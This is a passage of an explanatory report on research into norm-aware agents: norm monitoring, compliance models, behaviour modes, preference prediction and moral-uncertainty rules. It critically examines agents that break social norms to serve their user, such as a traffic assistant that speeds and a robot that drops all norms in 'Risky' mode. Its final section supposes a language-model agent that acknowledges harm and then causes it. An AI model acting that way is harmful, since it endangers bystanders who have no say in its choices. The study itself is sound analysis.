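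A second set of simulations used randomly generated actions and norms, including obligations and actions that depended on one another. On average, across different levels of observability, approximate reconstruction detected 74% more than the ordinary monitor. In small scenarios, full reconstruction did 21% better than the approximate method. The approximate monitor found 44% of violations even when it observed none of the agents' ordinary actions, because it could always detect when an agent did nothing, and each role allowed at most about a tenth of the possible actions, which often left few possibilities.

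### Choosing what to watch

Reconstruction uses whatever the monitor happens to observe. *Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016) addresses the earlier decision of which agents to watch when the monitor can't follow them all.

Suppose three people use a file-sharing system that forbids opening a file someone else has open. User u2 has file f1 open. The monitor can follow one user, so it lists what each could do next:

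- u1 can only start a session, so the monitor takes that action for granted.
- u2 can upload, download or close f1, none of which breaks the norm.
- u3 can end the session, open f2 or open f1, and the last of these is a violation.

The monitor ranks each user by multiplying the share of the user's possible actions that might violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation by the share that certainly would. For u3 both shares are 1/3, so the score is 1/9, or 0.11 (the paper's figure of 0.17 is a mistake). The others score 0 or need no watching, so the monitor follows u3.

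In random simulations, a monitor that could follow 40% of the agents caught 43% of violations when it chose them this way and 26% when it chose at random. The average relative gain was 57%. The team also encoded more than 2,900 US state rules on when health departments may release patients' data, and tested the monitor on simulated doctors, patients and requests. When it could follow 40% of the doctors, it caught 57% of violations by choosing selectively and 40% by choosing at random. The average gain was 32%.

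The ranking measures only how much opportunity each agent has to break the law, so a scrupulous doctor with many chances ranks above a careless one with few. Criado and Such suggest also using each agent's record where the monitor has one, though they did not test this.

In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) considers the equipment used to monitor norms. In one example, a smart home forbids its users to raise the temperature, to lower it, or to open the window while the air conditioning is on. The owner has a budget of 5. A climate controller, which records every use of the air conditioning, costs 5, and a window sensor costs 1.

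Buying the cheap sensor is useless. If someone switches on the air conditioning, raises the temperature and opens the window, the sensor registers the open window, but the monitor cannot determine whether the air conditioning is on, so it reports neither of the two violations. With the climate controller, the monitor detects the temperature change but not the open window.

In Criado's method, the value of monitoring equipment depends on how much of each norm it can observe, including the regulated action and the conditions that start and end the norm.

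| Equipment | Cost | No raising | No lowering | Window rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate controller | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| Window sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both devices together exceed the budget, so the method picks the climate controller. Its score of 2/3 is generous because the controller detects the conditions of the window rule but not the opening of the window, so it cannot detect violations of that rule on its own. In a larger system, this scoring could favour sensors that observe parts of many norms but cannot check any of them.

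Finding the best set of devices becomes impractical in large systems, so the monitor uses a faster search that adds promising devices step by step. In Criado's experiments, it detected more than other practical methods and slightly less than the optimum. The paper also proves that the monitor never reports a violation that did not happen, as long as its sensors are accurate and it starts with full knowledge of the situation.

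### Norms that nobody issued

In all these systems, someone writes the norm down before the agents encounter it. Even the n-BDI agents learn a norm only when an informant states it. Little of Criado's work deals with norm emergence, in which agents develop norms through their own interactions. In a 2011 survey with Argente and Botti, and in her thesis, she reviewed research on how norms form, but the thesis does not list emergence among its contributions.

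Criado comes closest to addressing how new norms arise in *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks*, written with Such and first released in 2015. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a remark that is fine among friends may be inappropriate among colleagues. Earlier computer models required someone to define the settings, roles and norms in advance, which nobody does on a social network.

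Criado and Such give each user an assistant agent that sees only the messages its user sends and receives. From these it infers which groups the user's contacts form and what information people in each group normally exchange. It warns the user before they send a message that seems inappropriate for its recipients or that would carry sensitive information from one group to another. In experiments, the assistants inferred the norms even when only a small proportion of users followed them and some users were malicious. The assistants also reduced inappropriate sharing while raising few unnecessary alerts.

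This is norm learning, since the users' habits exist before the assistants detect them. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues at Valencia surveyed the separate literature on emergence in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (2024). They emphasise the shape of the network connecting the agents, along with emotions and shared values. Criado's 2013 decision model includes emotions, but it uses them to decide whether to obey an existing norm.

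A later experiment with language models gives a cleaner demonstration. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. The agents were rewarded if their choices matched and penalised if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some populations favoured particular names even though the individual agents had shown no such preference. A minority of agents that consistently chose a different name could sometimes make the rest of the population switch to it.

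A shared name is a convention, and agents benefit from following it once the others do. Criado's norms often require an agent to give something up, as when the traffic assistant slows down against its user's wishes. The naming experiment therefore doesn't show that language-model agents would develop such norms or punish agents that broke them.

### When violations point to a bad norm

MaNEA treats every violation it detects as grounds for a sanction. Slavkovik and colleagues proposed in 2026 that some disobedience should instead count as a sign that the norm needs reform.

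Robot r2 illustrates why. Both of its exits led to occupied offices and the simulation did not let it wait, so it had no lawful move. Criado and Such acknowledge that their monitor does not settle who is responsible, and say that cases like this can help reveal badly designed norms. An agent may also have put itself in such a position, like a driver who starts to overtake and then has to speed. But Criado and Such assume in their model that a sanction follows whenever the monitor detects a violation, and they even suggest banning offenders whose exact act remains unknown.

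In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz propose a supervisor that automatically revises norms while the system is running if enforcing them appears ineffective. It decides using a Bayesian network, a model of how likely some events are given others.

MaNEA already has much of what such a supervisor would need. It announces every sanction and reward, and it can add or delete norms without stopping the system. It lacks a component that looks for patterns in the violations and decides when to change a norm. m-Water was designed for policy makers to do this themselves, by running the market under stricter and looser rules and comparing results such as the number of conflicts.

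## What do the models imply when a user's instructions conflict with social norms?

In the 2013 model, when a user's instructions conflict with social norms, the agent should do what the user would have done. Criado and colleagues observe that people in every society sometimes break rules deliberately, so an agent that always obeyed the rules would represent its user poorly.

In their traffic example, a user who had to instruct the agent for each norm would have to keep reprogramming it, because traffic rules vary by region and change over time. The same rule can also have different effects in different countries, because local attitudes to the law influence how people drive.

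The user's legal liability also gives them a fair claim to a say in the decision. But liability protects other people only if someone detects the violation and the user minds the penalty. A driver who speeds through a crowded area endangers people who have no say in how the agent weighs its motives.

### Can shame or sanctions restrain the user?

Society can influence the agent through sanctions and shame. The calculations below are not in the paper. They start from the traffic assistant's original scores of -0.9 for self-interest, 0.25 for expectation and 1 for emotion, and change only what the table states.

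| What changes | Willingness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all weights equal 1) | 0.12 | Obey |
| Emotion weight falls to 0.9 | 0.09 | Ignore |
| Emotion weight falls to 0 | -0.33 | Violate |
| Emotion weight falls to 0, but the user dreads the fine at strength 1 | 0.05 | Ignore |
| Only self-interest counts | -0.9 | Violate |

The car slows down only in the first row. Shame restrains only users who give it weight, and in this example reducing that weight by a tenth is enough to change the decision. Without shame, even the greatest possible fear of a fine can't make the assistant slow down.

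The formula has no separate term for harm to other people. The risk of an accident counts as fear because the user wants to avoid accidents. If only pedestrians would get hurt and the user didn't care about them, fear would be 0. With equal weights, the assistant would then slow down only if the norm's salience was above 0.95.

A defender of the model could reply that drivers can already speed without an agent's help, and that courts and platforms are responsible for stopping them. This reply is reasonable where a system like MaNEA detects the violations, but weak if most go undetected, as in Criado and Such's office simulations with few cameras.

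### Letting a controller set the strictness

In a simpler design, a human controller rather than the agent decides how strictly the agent follows norms. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) lets the controller choose one of three modes and change it during a task. Its example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations. The robot must collect gold, silver and iron, and a norm requires it to collect them in that order.

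| Mode | Where the robot may go | Order of collection | Steps in the sample plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Low-risk locations | As required | 14 |
| Normal | Low- and medium-risk locations | As required | 12 |
| Risky | Anywhere | Whatever is quickest | 7 |

After a switch, the robot makes a new plan from that point. The program evaluates each past action by the mode in force when the robot took it, much as new laws usually don't apply to old conduct. The robot doesn't anticipate switches, so a robot in Safe mode that can reach the gold but not the silver collects the gold and then waits indefinitely.

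In Safe and Normal modes, the robot never breaks an obligation, however much it would gain. Criado's agent weighs every norm against its user's desires, so it may break one. But in Risky mode the robot drops all norms at once, while the traffic assistant could break the speed rule and still obey the others.

The objection about users who order lawbreaking now applies to controllers. Glaze and Inclezan expect controllers to change modes sparingly, in emergencies such as rescues, but the architecture doesn't enforce this. An organisation could at least let someone who doesn't benefit from the violation choose the mode. The evaluation only measured computing time and had six people try the interface, so it provides little evidence about whether controllers would choose modes well.

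### From desires to values

The 2013 model represents particular desires, such as the wish not to slow down in area a1. Values are broader standards, such as safety or privacy, by which people judge what is worth wanting, so a user can want to speed and still value safety.

Jazon Szabo, Jose Such and Criado added values to a normative BDI architecture in *Understanding the role of values and norms in practical reasoning* (2020). Their paper explores how agents can reason in a value-aligned way about the norms that societies often use to protect their values, according to *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms* (2020), from Szabo's doctoral centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI.

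This could help with the speeding driver. If the assistant knows that the rain norm protects safety, it has a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on shame or a fine, and a reason to break the norm in the rare case where slowing down would be more dangerous. However, the 2020 paper aims to align the agent with its user's values as well as society's norms. If the user doesn't value strangers' safety, the agent might not value it either.

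Values are also hard to put into numbers. "Privacy matters more than convenience" ranks two values without quantifying them, but a choice between two apps may depend on how likely each is to leak data. Szabo, Such and Criado worked on this problem with Sanjay Modgil in 2022. In the centre's notice about that work, *Paper by Jazon Szabo on 'Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning'* (2022), Szabo says that values can be vague and approximate but can also require complex calculations, and describes the paper as a search for one mathematical formalism to cover both.

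### Predicting a user's preferences

To act as its user would, an agent must first find out what the user wants, and asking often doesn't work. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, cite a finding that people ignore cookie banners 70% of the time and click on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. In their example, a user asks a voice assistant about the weather, the weather app asks for access to the user's contacts, and the user agrees just to get the forecast.

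Their alternative is collaborative filtering, the technique that shops use to recommend products from the choices of similar customers. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, worked out the details and tested them. Each preference is a number from -1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). To fill a gap, the program does the following:

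1. It compares the user with others on the questions that both have answered, and adds up the differences.
2. It selects the users with the smallest totals.
3. It averages their preferences on the missing question.
4. It turns a clearly negative result into a prohibition and a clearly positive one into a permission. A result near zero produces no norm, and the device can ask the user.

Suppose users 1 and 2 both refuse to share data with the manufacturer of their voice assistant, while user 3 agrees. User 2 also refuses to share data with outside developers. The program predicts that user 1 would refuse this too, so it forbids sharing user 1's data with those developers. The earlier proposal turned strong approval into an obligation. Turning it into a permission makes more sense, since someone who is happy to share data rarely insists on it.

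The team tested the predictions on a survey in which 1,737 people rated how acceptable it was to share various kinds of data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The program predicted about 12,000 answers from 347 participants, using some of their other answers to find similar people. A harder test used the 100 participants whose answers varied most. The table gives the average distance from the real answer:

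| Prediction method | Main test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average of all participants | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Random guess | 1.61 | 1.88 |

Most people disliked sharing video-call data with the assistant's provider, for example, but the program correctly identified many who didn't mind.

A follow-up study with 47 people had less impressive results. Each person rated three predicted norms and three random ones for appropriateness. The predicted norms scored higher, but closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' average and a perfect score. Serramia and colleagues point out that even people's real preferences would probably not get a perfect score. A comparison with norms based on the survey average would have been more useful, because a device maker could easily use those as defaults.

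The team also proposed adjusting the cut-offs to the confidence of each prediction, but their example formula treats approval and disapproval differently. At full confidence, it creates a permission at 0.33 or above, but a prohibition only at -0.67 or below. A user with a predicted preference of 0.5 therefore gets a permission, while one at -0.5 gets no norm and may face another consent request.

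"Norm" has a different meaning here than in the traffic example. The speed rule comes from society and limits the user's actions, whereas these norms are rules for devices based on the user's own preferences. If a user and similar users all approved of secretly recording visitors, the program would permit it. The method can make an agent follow its user's preferences more closely, but it does not protect anyone else.

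Families often share a smart speaker, and a care robot may serve several people. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) use optimisation to find the smallest set of norms that covers as many of the users' preferences as possible. For instance, if three family members object to an app getting their voice recordings, one prohibition can cover all three preferences.

The agent is meant to follow the preferences of all its users. But if one user wants a smart speaker to share a recording and another objects in the same situation, no norm can satisfy both. Norms that cover most preferences can also leave out the one that matters most to someone. Visitors whose voices the speaker picks up are not users, so their preferences count only if a user shares them.

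### When people disagree about ethics

An agent could take its moral standards from society instead of its user, but it would then have to deal with moral disagreement. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that gives some credence to each of several ethical theories. The credence given to a theory measures how much support the theory has in society, and the credences add up to 1. Under each theory, every available act has a score, which is negative if the act is bad.

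The most influential rule for combining the scores, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each score by the theory's credence and adds up the results. Suppose a theory with 10% credence scores an act at -100, and a theory with 90% credence scores it at 1. Both score doing nothing at 0. (These numbers are not from the paper.)

expected score = 0.1 × (-100) + 0.9 × 1 = -9.1

The agent does nothing, even though the theory with 90% credence favours the act. This is the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with little support determines the outcome because its scores are extreme.

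The paper's median rule sorts the scores and takes the one with at most half the credence below it and at most half above. Here that score is 1, because only 10% of the credence lies below it and none lies above, so the agent acts. It would still act if the unlikely theory's score for the act were -1,000,000.

The paper's example is a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. Through an open door on the right, it sees a collapsed person who will die unless the robot controls the flames. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has time for only one room. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two. The paper's version of deontology, an ethics of duties, favours the person in plain danger.

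| | Utilitarianism (99% credence) | Deontology (1% credence) | Expected score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | -1 | -10,000 | -100.99 | -1 |
| Right room | -2 | -1,000 | -11.98 | -2 |

The robot goes right under the expected score and left under the median. A third rule, the trimmed mean, drops the most extreme theories at each end, up to a chosen share of the credence, and averages the rest. If that share is 10%, the robot drops deontology and goes left.

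Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and acts, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would determine the ranking. They also prove general results about which rules are fanatical. The expected-score rule is fanatical for every k, however small. The trimmed mean protects against added theories only up to the share it trims, and the median protects against any group of theories with less than half the credence.

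Under the median rule, a theory with more than 50% of the credence overrides all the others, an obvious drawback that Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. If an act is mildly good according to theories with 51% of the credence and catastrophic according to theories with the other 49%, the agent goes ahead. This matters for the people a norm is supposed to protect. Szabo and colleagues mention the ban on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. A theory on which the ban is absolute would have no effect if most of the credence went to a theory that allowed torture in the case at hand. They suggest moderate trimming as a compromise but leave the right amount to future work.

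All these rules also assume that the theories' scores share a common scale, so that a utilitarian -1 and a deontological -1,000 are comparable. The paper doesn't say how to obtain such scores.

The 2013 compliance model also uses a weighted average, but it limits each motive to a score between -1 and 1. A motive with 10% of the total weight can therefore shift willingness by at most 0.1. This limit prevents fanaticism, but it also narrows the scale. If the user wants to avoid a dented bumper and a death as strongly as the model allows, both motives score 1.

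### Ranking without preset weights

Someone still has to choose the weights in the 2013 model, and a more recent method tries to avoid this. In *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, López-García, Criado and Such (2026) argue that fixed weights let the biases of whoever sets them affect the result. Their framework, FUW-VBDM, treats the weights as unknowns. Methods of this kind calculate the lowest and highest score each action could get under any permitted weights.

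The accompanying ranking method, Rankzzy, accepts both measurements and vague judgements. It represents a judgement such as "fairly safe" as a fuzzy number, a range of values that fit the description to different degrees. López-García and colleagues prove that it is consistent for any admissible settings and report that it reduces the computation needed for large problems. They demonstrate it on an example.

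Without set weights, the traffic assistant's scores don't settle whether it should slow down. In a rough calculation, if the three weights can take any values that add up to 1, its willingness to slow down ranges from -0.9 to 1, which gives no guidance. If each weight must be at least 0.2, the range narrows to between -0.29 and 0.47, which still includes obeying, ignoring and violating the norm. This calculation uses the general idea of variable weights, not Rankzzy's own formulas.

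To get a clear answer, someone has to narrow the permitted weights further, and that person has much of the power the user had in the 2013 model. This could be an advantage if a regulator or manufacturer used that power to set a minimum weight for other people's interests, which users couldn't reduce to zero.

### An application to language-model agents

The following application is this report's, not Criado's. Suppose a language-model agent says, when asked, that an act would harm someone, but then performs it during a task.

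An engineer could look up why one of Criado's agents violated a norm. The agent may not have believed that the norm applied, it may have given the norm a low salience, or the user's goals may have outweighed it. To look for similar causes in a language model, researchers could state during the task that the norm applies, stress its importance or add a penalty, and see which change affects the model's behaviour.

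Criado's models assume that an agent's judgement of a norm feeds into its decision. If nothing connects the two in a language model, they can't explain a gap between what it says about a norm and what it does. In n-BDI, programmers write the bridge rules that make this connection. A language model answers a question about a norm and acts in a task on separate occasions, and no such rule makes the action depend on the answer. Adding an explicit norm module would help only if the module could block or change the action. If the module only gave advice, the language model could agree and still carry out the act.
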